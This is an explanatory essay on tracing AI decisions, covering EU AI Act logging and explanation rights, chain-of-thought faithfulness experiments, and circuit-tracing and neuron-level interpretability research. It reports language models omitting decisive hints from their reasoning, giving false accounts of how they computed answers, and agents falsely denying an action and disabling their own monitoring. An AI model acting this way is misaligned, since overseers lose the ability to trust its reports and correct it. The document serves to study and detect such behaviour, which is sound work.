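This is a reason to investigate the filter, and a regulator might well act on it. But it is evidence about applicants in general, and Nadia wants to know about herself. To get from one to the other, assume that people with breaks are otherwise just like the rest, and that a break never raises anyone's score. Without their breaks, the filter would then have rejected 40% of the 200, or 80 people. It actually rejected 140, so the break made the difference for 60 of them:

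(140 − 80) / 140 ≈ 43%

Given only these figures, there is a 43% chance that Nadia's break caused her rejection. Data on more applicants would make the estimate more precise, but would not show whether she is one of the 60 or one of the 80. If the first assumption is wrong, perhaps because people with breaks more often lack the certificate, the estimate is wrong too.

To find out whether the break made the difference for Nadia, the auditor needs to rerun her application without it and change nothing else. If the score rises from 54 to 63, the break made the difference. If the score rises only to 56, the break didn't make the difference alone, and the auditor should try changing the certificate and the layout, separately and together with the break. The auditor needs the application as the software read it and a working copy of version 3.2 to run these tests. Article 12 doesn't expressly require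 anyone to keep either for a recruitment filter.

If the employer's software kept the best 50 applicants instead of everyone above a pass mark, Nadia's rejection would also depend on the other applicants. The auditor would have to preserve the whole pool of applications and rerun the software on it.

Providers can keep better records than the law requires. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to Article 12, recommends logging each output with its context, giving every dataset a unique identifier, and numbering each training run so that engineers can reconstruct how a model was built. An engineer who had established that the filter penalised career breaks could use these records to look for the penalty's origin in the past hiring decisions used for training. The guide also presents the output log as a way to identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour, though only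 a rerun can confirm that an input was the cause.

### What the employer has to tell her

*Article 86* of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives Nadia a separate right to an explanation if the employer based its decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played and of the main elements of the decision.

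Suppose the employer writes:

"Our software scored your application below the pass mark, and a recruiter confirmed the result. The main elements were your experience, qualifications and employment history."

The explanation is entirely true and arguably covers both things Article 86 requires. Nadia could infer from it that the software played a large part, but not whether the break or the certificate led to her rejection. The mention of a recruiter could also lead her to believe that somebody had read her application.

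A more useful answer would be "Without the two-year break, you would have scored 63, and the pass mark was 60." She could dispute that, and an auditor could check it. Article 86 doesn't expressly require this kind of answer, although the EU Court of Justice suggested something similar for credit profiles under the GDPR.

How much Article 86 requires will depend on what people think an explanation is for. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, says the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), similarly describes an explanation as often necessary for claiming compensation or going to court. The employer's first letter fails by that standard because Nadia wouldn't know what to challenge.

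The employer must give the explanation, although the provider usually has the model. Providers must supply instructions that help employers interpret the output, but an employer that receives only a score may still be unable to work out what lowered it. Article 86 also does not require the explanation to draw on the logs, so the employer could write its letter without opening them, and Nadia would have no way of knowing.

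The right also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The GDPR's version mainly covers decisions made without real human involvement, so Article 86 matters most when a person decides with the help of a system's output. Nadia's case is borderline, because a court might not count 40 seconds for 212 people as real human involvement. A legal commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical impact, given the GDPR.

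It isn't clear whether the right in Article 86 already applies. The Future of Privacy Forum lists only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III as postponed for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it took effect with most of the Act on 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying recruitment systems as high-risk are postponed until December 2027. If an applicant rejected this month claimed the right, the employer could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet.

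### Tracing a system back to its makers

The logging rules grew out of a broader idea of traceability. In its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the expert group that advised the European Commission placed traceability under transparency, alongside explainability and communication. It asked developers to document the algorithms, the system's decisions, and the data, including how they gathered and labelled it. The group hoped this would help people find out why a decision was wrong. For Nadia's filter, the documentation would show, for instance, who labelled past employees as good hires and on what basis.

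Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) argues that records should go beyond documentation and connect how a system was built, and for what purpose, with what it did, so that they explain why it behaves as it does. Kroll compared how AI principles and policy documents from around the world describe traceability, turned those descriptions into software requirements, and looked for gaps in the tools available to meet them.

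The purpose can be important in a dispute. Suppose the provider's design notes show that engineers added a penalty for career breaks because customers had complained about staff leaving early. An overseer could then ask whether breaks predict early departures and, if they do, whether that justifies the penalty. The 2021 definition leaves out such design choices, so it would count Nadia's rejection as traceable once she could find the penalty, even if no one could explain why it was there.

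### Tracing a decision to a responsible person

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that people have meaningful human control over an autonomous system only if it meets two conditions. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of its situation. "Tracing" requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects. The concern is that a machine could do serious harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

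In the fifth chapter of the 2026 dissertation, Verhagen tries to measure traceability in teams of firefighters and robots that divide decisions between them, including moral ones. The evaluation method draws on expert knowledge and combines objective and subjective indicators of traceability with the reasons behind the outcomes. Using both kinds of indicator is sensible, because a commander may feel in control of a robot without knowing what it is doing. The chapter also treats control as a matter of degree and outcomes as a proxy for it, but a good outcome is weak evidence of control because it may be due to luck.

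Verhagen then used the method to study how an agent's autonomy and explanations affect people in morally sensitive situations. The findings suggest that people prefer being more involved to having a more autonomous agent, and that they take on more moral responsibility when the agent explains the possible consequences. This is encouraging for tracing in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense. But explaining possible consequences can make a commander feel responsible without revealing what led the robot to its decision.

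Applied to Nadia's rejection, the different senses of traceability call for different evidence:

| Sense | Whom it mainly serves | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12, as CEN's draft reads it | authorities and the provider | logs that show which version ran and whether it stayed within its purpose |
| Expert group | developers, auditors and people affected | documents on the data, the algorithm and the decisions |
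| Kroll | overseers who hold the makers to account | records that link the reason for the penalty to its effect on scores |
| Meaningful human control | people harmed, and anyone assigning responsibility | a person who understood the filter and accepts responsibility for it |
| 2021 definition | the system's users | a way to find out what produced the score of 54 |

The last row fits this example only loosely, because the 2021 paper was written with a robot's teammates in mind. Here the recruiter is the user, and Nadia never uses the software.

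A company's compliance with the logging rules doesn't determine whether it can find the cause of a decision. The five-line log would probably satisfy CEN's draft, but nobody could use it to find out why Nadia scored 54. A provider that broke the law by switching off its log might still have her application and version 3.2 on a server, and an engineer could use them to identify the cause in an afternoon.

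Finding the cause of a decision is also separate from finding someone who can answer for it. The head of recruitment might understand the filter's weaknesses, have chosen to use it anyway and be willing to answer for every rejection, without knowing what lowered this particular score. Or a rerun might prove that the career break lowered it, but the engineer who added the penalty had left years ago and nobody at either company had known it existed. Nadia would then know the cause, but nobody would have understood the filter well enough to answer for it.

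## A language model that leaves the real reason out of its reasoning

The software that rejected Nadia gave a score but no reasons. A language model in the same job could give a page of reasons, because many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. Agents built on these models often write a few paragraphs about the task before taking an action, such as sending an email or placing an order.

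A model's written reasoning reads like an explanation, and researchers often treat it as one. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers that feature chain of thought. In about 22% of them, a central claim held only if a model's written reasoning reflected how it reached its output. Among papers on autonomous systems, the share was 38% (14 of 37).

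Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign. The car's written reasoning reports no obstacles ahead, so the engineers who rely on it look for the wrong fault.

A program assembled the coffee agent's answers from the beliefs and goals the agent had used. A language model instead generates both its written reasoning and its answer as text, and the reasoning may or may not determine the answer.

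### One question, asked twice

Researchers can test the link by introducing a reason of their own. For example, an invented exam question might ask which planet has the shortest day, with the options (A) Mars, (B) Jupiter, (C) Saturn and (D) Neptune.

1. A researcher gives the model the question, and it picks B, which is correct.
2. She asks again in a fresh conversation and adds one sentence: a Stanford professor who is an expert in astronomy believes the answer is C.
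3. The model now picks C. She keeps the case because the answer has changed to the one in the hint. If the model had stayed with B or moved to D, she would have set the question aside.
4. She reads the reasoning behind the second answer. It states that gas giants rotate fastest and that Saturn's flattened shape points to very rapid rotation, so Saturn has the shortest day.
5. The reasoning doesn't mention the professor, so she counts the case as an omission.

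The professor's opinion is a percept, and the researcher changed nothing else, so this is a counterfactual test of its influence. The hint passes.

Someone who saw only the second conversation's reasoning would wrongly infer that the cause was a mistaken belief about how fast Saturn turns. They might check the claim about its shape, find that Saturn is flattened, and trust the explanation more. To discover their error, they would have to rerun the conversation without the professor.

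The hint has to favour an answer that the model wouldn't otherwise give. If the professor had backed Jupiter, the hint and the model's own knowledge might each have been enough to produce that answer, like the two smoke detectors, and removing the hint would not have changed it.

In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading hint in 67% to 76% of cases, and many left the hint out of their reasoning in those cases too. This omission need not be a problem for tracing the answer, because the hint didn't change it.

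A model may also change its answer by chance. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers change to the hinted option when the hint is added, but 30 of those would have changed to it if the model had been asked again without the hint. If the hint appears in the reasoning in 180 of the 300 cases, the measured rate of mentioning it is 60%. If it appears in none of the 30 chance cases, the rate among answers changed by the hint is 180 out of 270, or 67%.

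### How often the reasoning mentions the hint

The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), which tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the researchers gave a hint by reordering the options in the worked examples so that the correct one always had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often followed this pattern, but their reasoning never mentioned it. When the pattern led to a wrong answer, the models still argued for that answer in detail. Biased prompts like this one reduced accuracy by as much as 36%.

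In its 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Anthropic, which makes Claude, used six types of hint to test two models trained to write long chains of thought. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so readers can't treat thoroughness as a sign that a model has given its real reason.

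Young repeated the experiment in 2026 on 12 models with publicly available weights, from developers including DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, OpenAI and NVIDIA. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six types of hint. The table lists the five types that were written out as text. Young used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

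| What the hint tells the model | Answers changed | Reasoning acknowledges the hint |
|---|---|---|
| it chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| a Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| tags attached to the question list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| the automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

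The sixth type moved the hinted option to position A. It changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of these comparisons.

Overall, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of 10,276 cases, or 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it.

Models acknowledged hints most often when using them would break a rule. Young describes an earlier study of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles that found an even larger contrast, with the model acknowledging 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. So a user who has seen a model mention a suspicious input can't assume it will mention an innocent one.

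Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's. Young suggests that the figures differ because the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since Anthropic's study, and the two studies judged acknowledgement differently.

The last of these can make a large difference. Young also scored the same cases with a second method, which first searched for words such as "professor" and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of language models. For the professor hint, this method gave a rate of 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from the Claude judge. The word search counted any mention, whereas the Claude judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. So the models apparently mentioned the professor nearly every time, but in almost half the cases they didn't present the opinion as a reason for the answer. Such a mention still helps somewhat with tracing,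 because it gives the reader a possible cause to test.

Most users read the answer and skip the reasoning, if they can see it at all. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and the final answer only 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Planted hints are artificial, but researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictory answers. Suppose a model says yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped. If it gives a different argument for each answer, at least one of the arguments probably didn't produce the answer it supports. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful in this study, but not entirely.

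### Leaving out a cause or giving a false one

A written explanation has to leave out nearly everything that happens inside a model, so an omission may show only that the explanation is incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint experiment confuses incompleteness with unfaithfulness. The hint may have changed the reasoning, which may then have changed the answer.

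In the planet example, the professor's opinion could have led the model to look for facts in Saturn's favour, and those facts could have produced answer C. Or the opinion could have settled the answer directly, with the facts as decoration. A researcher could tell these apart by combining the question from one conversation with the reasoning from the other, after cutting the last line that states the answer:

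| Question | Reasoning the model continues from | Answer if the hint works through the reasoning | Answer if it works directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| without the hint | written with the hint | C | B |
| with the hint | written without the hint | B | C |

Zaman and Srivastava used a method of this kind, called causal mediation analysis, and found that unmentioned hints can act partly through the written text. In such a case, the sentence about Saturn's shape does help cause the answer, but the hint is an earlier cause that the text leaves out. The reader is like someone who learns that Jo believed Ann was out, but not that the belief came from an old calendar. Giving the model correct figures for Saturn might fix this answer, but the model would be just as open to a professor's hint on another question.

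Another of their tests replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the text had contributed to the original answer. Among cases labelled unfaithful in the hint experiment, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for each question. With the professor hint, Google's small model gemma-3-4b had close to a 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that many omissions come from compression. It sounds more reassuring than it is. If the model mentioned the hint in just 13% of attempts, the chance of at least one mention would be

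1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A user normally gets one chain of thought, which at that rate would leave out the professor 87% of the time. When the hints were tags or visual marks, extra attempts hardly helped.

Whether such omissions count as unfaithful depends on the definition. Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to include every causally important factor, and a decisive hint is surely one. For tracing a decision, whether the explanation is called unfaithful matters less than how far back through the causes the user needs to go.

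### When the model needs the written steps

A model may leave out a hint because it doesn't need to write about it. A language model generates text in small pieces, and it can work out something as simple as "the answer is C" in the calculation for a single piece. Harder problems take more steps than one calculation allows, so the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly suggests that statements in a chain of thought usually have a function, and that models omit information when stating it doesn't help.

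The evaluation organisation METR tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B maths questions that each model had got wrong in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. A model that then answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue.

Some of the 131 clues gave the answer directly, while others required the model to work it out. In one of the latter, two colleagues discuss a brainteaser by email. A donkey bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8, and the answer to the maths question is 4 more than the original length, or 3 + 8 + 4 = 15.

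METR collected 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing out their reasoning. It found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue.

This is strong evidence that hard reasoning shows up in the text, but METR's standard is looser than a user needs for tracing. METR counts reasoning as faithful if it either shows every major step or acknowledges the clue. In METR's illustration, reasoning that works through the clue's arithmetic but attributes it to a dream meets this standard, so a reader could follow the calculation and still be wrong about where it came from. When METR asked only whether the reasoning mentioned the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues.

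METR also used what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, because without it Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. The prompt may have made the models mention clues more often than they normally would.

A model's reasoning can be useful to an investigator even when it leaves out the clue. METR gave a second language model the question and the reasoning, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had used one. The second model caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without. If only 100 in 10,000 runs used a clue, it would flag about 99 of them and 376 others. Roughly four in five flags would then be false, so a flag would be only a reason to look further.

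Newer models show a similar divide between simple and complex hints. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot and Hao, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 60 science questions. Some hints gave the answer outright. Others required a small calculation, such as (X + D) mod 4, with letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. The hinted answer is therefore C.

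With simple hints, every model more often followed the hint without mentioning it than picked the same option when given no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the largest difference was 5 points.

That result is less conclusive because the models rarely followed the complex hints at all. Dhoot and Hao acknowledge that a model might be unable to decode a hint, or might just be less inclined to follow it. In a second experiment, they looked at hints that some models could decode without writing anything down. The models still mentioned most of the hints they followed, and the omission rate never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and task.

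Models differ in which tasks require written steps. Most of the models had to write out their steps to multiply large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 didn't. If this continues, stronger models will need written reasoning for fewer tasks, and it may become harder to infer the causes of simple decisions from what they write.

Another way to find out whether a model uses its written steps is to put an error in one of them. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that small models had answered correctly, changed one step in the reasoning, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. An error led Google's Gemma 2 9B to a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time on school maths, compared with 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on hard reasoning tasks.

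In nearly all the school maths cases, the model went on to reach the right answer without commenting on the error. A reader would see a false step followed by a correct result, and might think the result depended on that step.

Jia and Mu attribute almost all the variation to how hard the task is for the model, but the kind of error also seems to matter. On multi-step arithmetic problems from the hard set, a changed number misled Gemma 64.5% of the time, while misleading statements did so at most about 24% of the time. Jia and Mu note that their test shows whether the text affects the answer, but not whether it describes the calculation behind it.

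In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern by examining activity inside two larger models. They could read the final answer from this activity long before the text revealed it, especially on easy questions. The models showed more signs of genuine reasoning on the hardest questions.

### Tracing what an agent did

An exam question has one planted hint, but an agent at work may read dozens of documents before it acts. Suppose a purchasing agent orders office chairs from a supplier called Norris. In its written reasoning, the agent cites a low price and delivery by Thursday. The log is complete, with all 40 items the agent read, its reasoning and the order. One item is an email in which a manager praises Norris.

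An engineer who suspects the email can test it the same way as the 3D printer's faulty score, by repeating the choice with and without the email, say 20 times each. She has to stop the agent when it chooses a supplier, because a different choice would change what the agent reads next.

She knew what to remove because she had a suspicion, just as the researchers knew which hint they had planted. Without a suspicion, she would have to test each of the 40 items in turn, which takes 800 runs at 20 runs per item. If two emails praise Norris and either alone is enough to produce the decision, she will wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Removing every pair in turn would catch this, but there are 780 pairs, so it would take another 15,600 runs.

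The written reasoning can shorten the search by giving her the first factors to test. She could start with the price and the delivery date. If changing them doesn't change the order, she would know that the explanation left out something that was enough on its own to produce the order.

Asking the agent afterwards produces more text that needs checking. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had falsely denied an action and that the company did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

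A log of actions can show that an agent's denial is false without showing why the agent made the denial or took the action. If the purchasing agent claimed it had never opened the manager's email, the engineer could disprove this from the log in seconds, but she still wouldn't know why it had made the claim.

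## A language model that misdescribes how it adds

The engineer in the last example can find out that an email changed the purchasing agent's order, but not how the model got from the email to the order. Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internal computation and sometimes compare it with the model's own explanation.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compared how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time, added two numbers with how it said it had added them. Asked for 36 + 59 in one word, the model correctly answered 95. Asked how it got there, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9, which is the method taught in schools. But the researchers found that one part of its calculation had estimated that the sum was near 92, another had worked out that it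 ended in 5, and together they had produced 95.

The model wrote its explanation after it had answered, so the explanation can't have produced the answer of 95. In the hint experiment, by contrast, the reasoning came first and could affect the answer. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add by a different process. Its explanation therefore may not match the method it uses.

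### A more readable substitute

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and processes them in a series of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then thousands of small units called neurons transform it. Researchers have found neurons hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team got around this by training a second network to reproduce the neurons' output using different units, called features. The training penalised the network for using many features at once, which tends to give each feature a narrower meaning. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it, so one that responds to mentions of Texas is labelled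 "Texas".

Replacing the neurons with the features gives a "replacement model". For each prompt, the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model and add a correction wherever the features' output differs from the neurons'. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

They then draw an attribution graph, which leads from the prompt through the active features to one output token. Each arrow has a size:

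contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

A feature adds up its incoming contributions and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a feature for "6 + 9" gets 3 from "ends in 6" and 3 from "ends in 9", and needs more than 5. Neither is enough alone, so each passes the but-for test.

The graph for even a short prompt can contain millions of arrows. A program removes the parts with little influence, which typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. The smaller graph can still contain hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers group similar features by hand and draw a simpler diagram.

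### From 36 and 59 to 95

Addition is unusually easy to study because researchers can test a feature on every case. They ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. The diagram for 36 + 59 has two main routes:

| Stage | Rough route | Last-digit route |
|---|---|---|
| read the numbers | one is near 36, the other near 60 | one ends in 6, the other in 9 |
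| combine them | near 36 plus near 60 | 6 + 9 |
| describe the sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

The features in the middle row work like entries in a memorised addition table. The labels are approximate, so numbers near 36 and 60 can lead to a sum "near 92". Ameisen and colleagues also found a third route of medium precision.

Two incomplete results are enough because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. The nearest to 92 is 95, which is 3 away, while 85 is 7 away. If the rough estimate had been 89, the nearest would have been 85. The estimate covers the whole sum, so the model doesn't need to carry a digit.

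Lindsey and colleagues also drew a graph starting from the model's answer of 95 in the conversation where it was asked to explain itself. They found the same features, so the model's explanation of that calculation was wrong.

The "6 + 9" feature is active in text that doesn't look like a sum. For example, it is active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 + 9", the model predicted 1998 instead.

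### Testing the graph on the real model

The graph describes the replacement model, so it gives only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers change features while Haiku itself is running and check whether the effects match the hypothesis. This is a counterfactual test of a cause inside the model. For 36 + 59, they set the features in one group at a time to the negative of their usual values.

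Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the rough route but not the last-digit route. Suppressing "ends in 6" did the reverse, and Haiku answered 98, as if it had found the last digit by adding 9 and 9. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

These answers alone don't rule out carrying, since someone who added 9 and 9 and carried the 1 would also write 98. Stronger evidence against it comes from suppressing the last-digit route, which left the features for "near 92" mostly intact. If the 9 in 95 had depended on a 1 from that route, the estimate should have fallen to the eighties. A weak carrying mechanism could still exist outside the graph, but the model evidently has another way of getting the tens digit.

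A user who believed the explanation might expect the model to make a schoolchild's mistakes, such as forgetting to carry the 1 and answering 85. But a rough estimate that was too low could also produce 85, so the user couldn't tell from that mistake which method the model had used.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In another example, the researchers gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". It might have worked out that the state was Texas, or it might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. Asking about other cities wouldn't show which it did, because it could have memorised those pairs too.

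The graph shows both a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" and a longer one. On the longer route, "Dallas" activates "Texas", "capital" activates features for naming a capital, and these together lead to "Austin".

When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the features for naming a capital barely changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals.

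The most informative test used a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland. The researchers found the features for "California" there, then suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" on the Dallas prompt. Haiku answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the percept was the same and only the intermediate step had changed, as when someone corrects Jo's belief about Ann without moving Ann.

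Calling that step a belief takes some interpretation. Mota and Sridharan's robot stores a whole statement, such as "the green can is on the white block", whereas a "Texas" feature shows only that something about Texas is active. Its place in the graph suggests that it stands for the state containing Dallas. The swap supports this, because the model then used "California" as the state whose capital it had to name. Some swaps needed a much stronger intervention, especially when the new place was not a US state.

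Lindsey and colleagues used the same approach on a case of false reasoning. Haiku was asked to multiply cos(23423) by 5, but it can't calculate that cosine directly. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it. The graph shows that it worked backwards from the user's answer, since 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8, and when the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning led to the new one. The researchers could therefore trace how the user's hint changed the reasoning, whereas the hint experiments show only from outside that a hint changed an answer.

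### What the graphs leave out

These examples are cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the findings cover a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Some of the rest is missing because the features copy the neurons' output imperfectly. The replacement for Haiku reproduced that output with an average error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also ran a replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model without correcting its errors, on prompts that left out the easiest predictions. It chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The corrections for these errors appear in the graph as nodes with no inputs and no readable meaning. When a user asked Haiku for malicious software in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled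 words were corrections, so nobody could trace why Haiku refused.

Attention is a bigger gap in the method, which copies the model's attention patterns but doesn't explain what produced them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces its answer, B, to a feature that was active on option B, but doesn't show how Haiku determined that 1945 was right. For the same reason, the researchers couldn't find out what made Haiku use the hint in the cosine problem.

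The graphs also show only active features, although an inactive feature can matter just as much. For example, Haiku names Michael Jordan's sport but declines to name one for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. Its "can't answer" features are on by default, and recognising Jordan suppresses them. The researchers found this by comparing the two prompts.

People do much of the interpreting. They label and group the features by hand, and someone with practice can usually understand a graph within one to two hours, not counting the tests that follow. Labels can be wrong even for arithmetic. The researchers first labeled a "6 + 9" feature as "the sum ends in 5" because numbers ending in 5 tended to follow it in ordinary text. They noticed the mistake only because they could check every sum. No such complete check exists for a feature related to, say, refusing a request.

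The researchers also had some latitude in how they ran the tests. They usually suppressed whole groups of features, tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a feature can influence the answer, but it may exaggerate how much the feature mattered in the original run.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that if someone used these graphs to look for dangerous reasoning and found none, there would be a significant chance that they had missed it.

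### Back to the neurons

If researchers could read neurons after all, they could trace the model itself instead of an imperfect copy. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that features did better than neurons on all their measures, but later work has reopened the question. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons split up a model's activity as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders, a related kind of substitute, and built a method for tracing causes through neurons directly.

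In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary checks of one open model, about 90% of these had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

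*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion, provides firmer evidence from another open model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's specialised sections raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a second language model could distinguish passages that would activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

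Shorter lists of neurons should make tracing easier, but the lists seem to get longer as models get larger. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, also made a case for neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, which makes sense because the neuron promotes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

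They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Anyone who switches off neurons one at a time may therefore conclude that none of them mattered, as with the two smoke detectors. Reading neurons also doesn't explain attention, so the question about the Second World War would still need another method.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

The addition example shows a self-report that doesn't match the process it describes. Researchers can test whether a report can ever come from the state it names by changing that state and seeing whether the report changes too. In 2025, Anthropic published introspection experiments in which researchers planted a concept inside a model and tested whether the model could detect it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes newer, similar experiments.

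The Jacobian lens is a tool that finds, for each word in Claude's vocabulary, the pattern of internal activity that makes Claude more likely to produce that word at some later point. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before Claude answered "soccer". When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", Claude reported that it had been thinking of rugby.

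In another experiment, researchers told Claude that someone might have planted a thought in its mind and asked what it noticed. They had planted the pattern for "lightning", and Claude reported a thought about lightning. According to Anthropic, this worked for many other concepts.

So the planted state caused the report. It is harder to tell whether Claude noticed the state, because the lens picks out patterns that make a word more likely. Planting "lightning" might make Claude write "lightning" in answer to almost any open question. Other tests avoid this problem because the answer isn't the planted word. The researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and its answer changed from 8 to 6 when they replaced "spider" with "ant". Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to match.

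A model's report can also come from the internal state it names even when that state doesn't drive the behaviour. Researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal state. Claude then said the language was French when asked to name it, but wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. A user who relied on Claude's answer would be wrong about what it was using to write.

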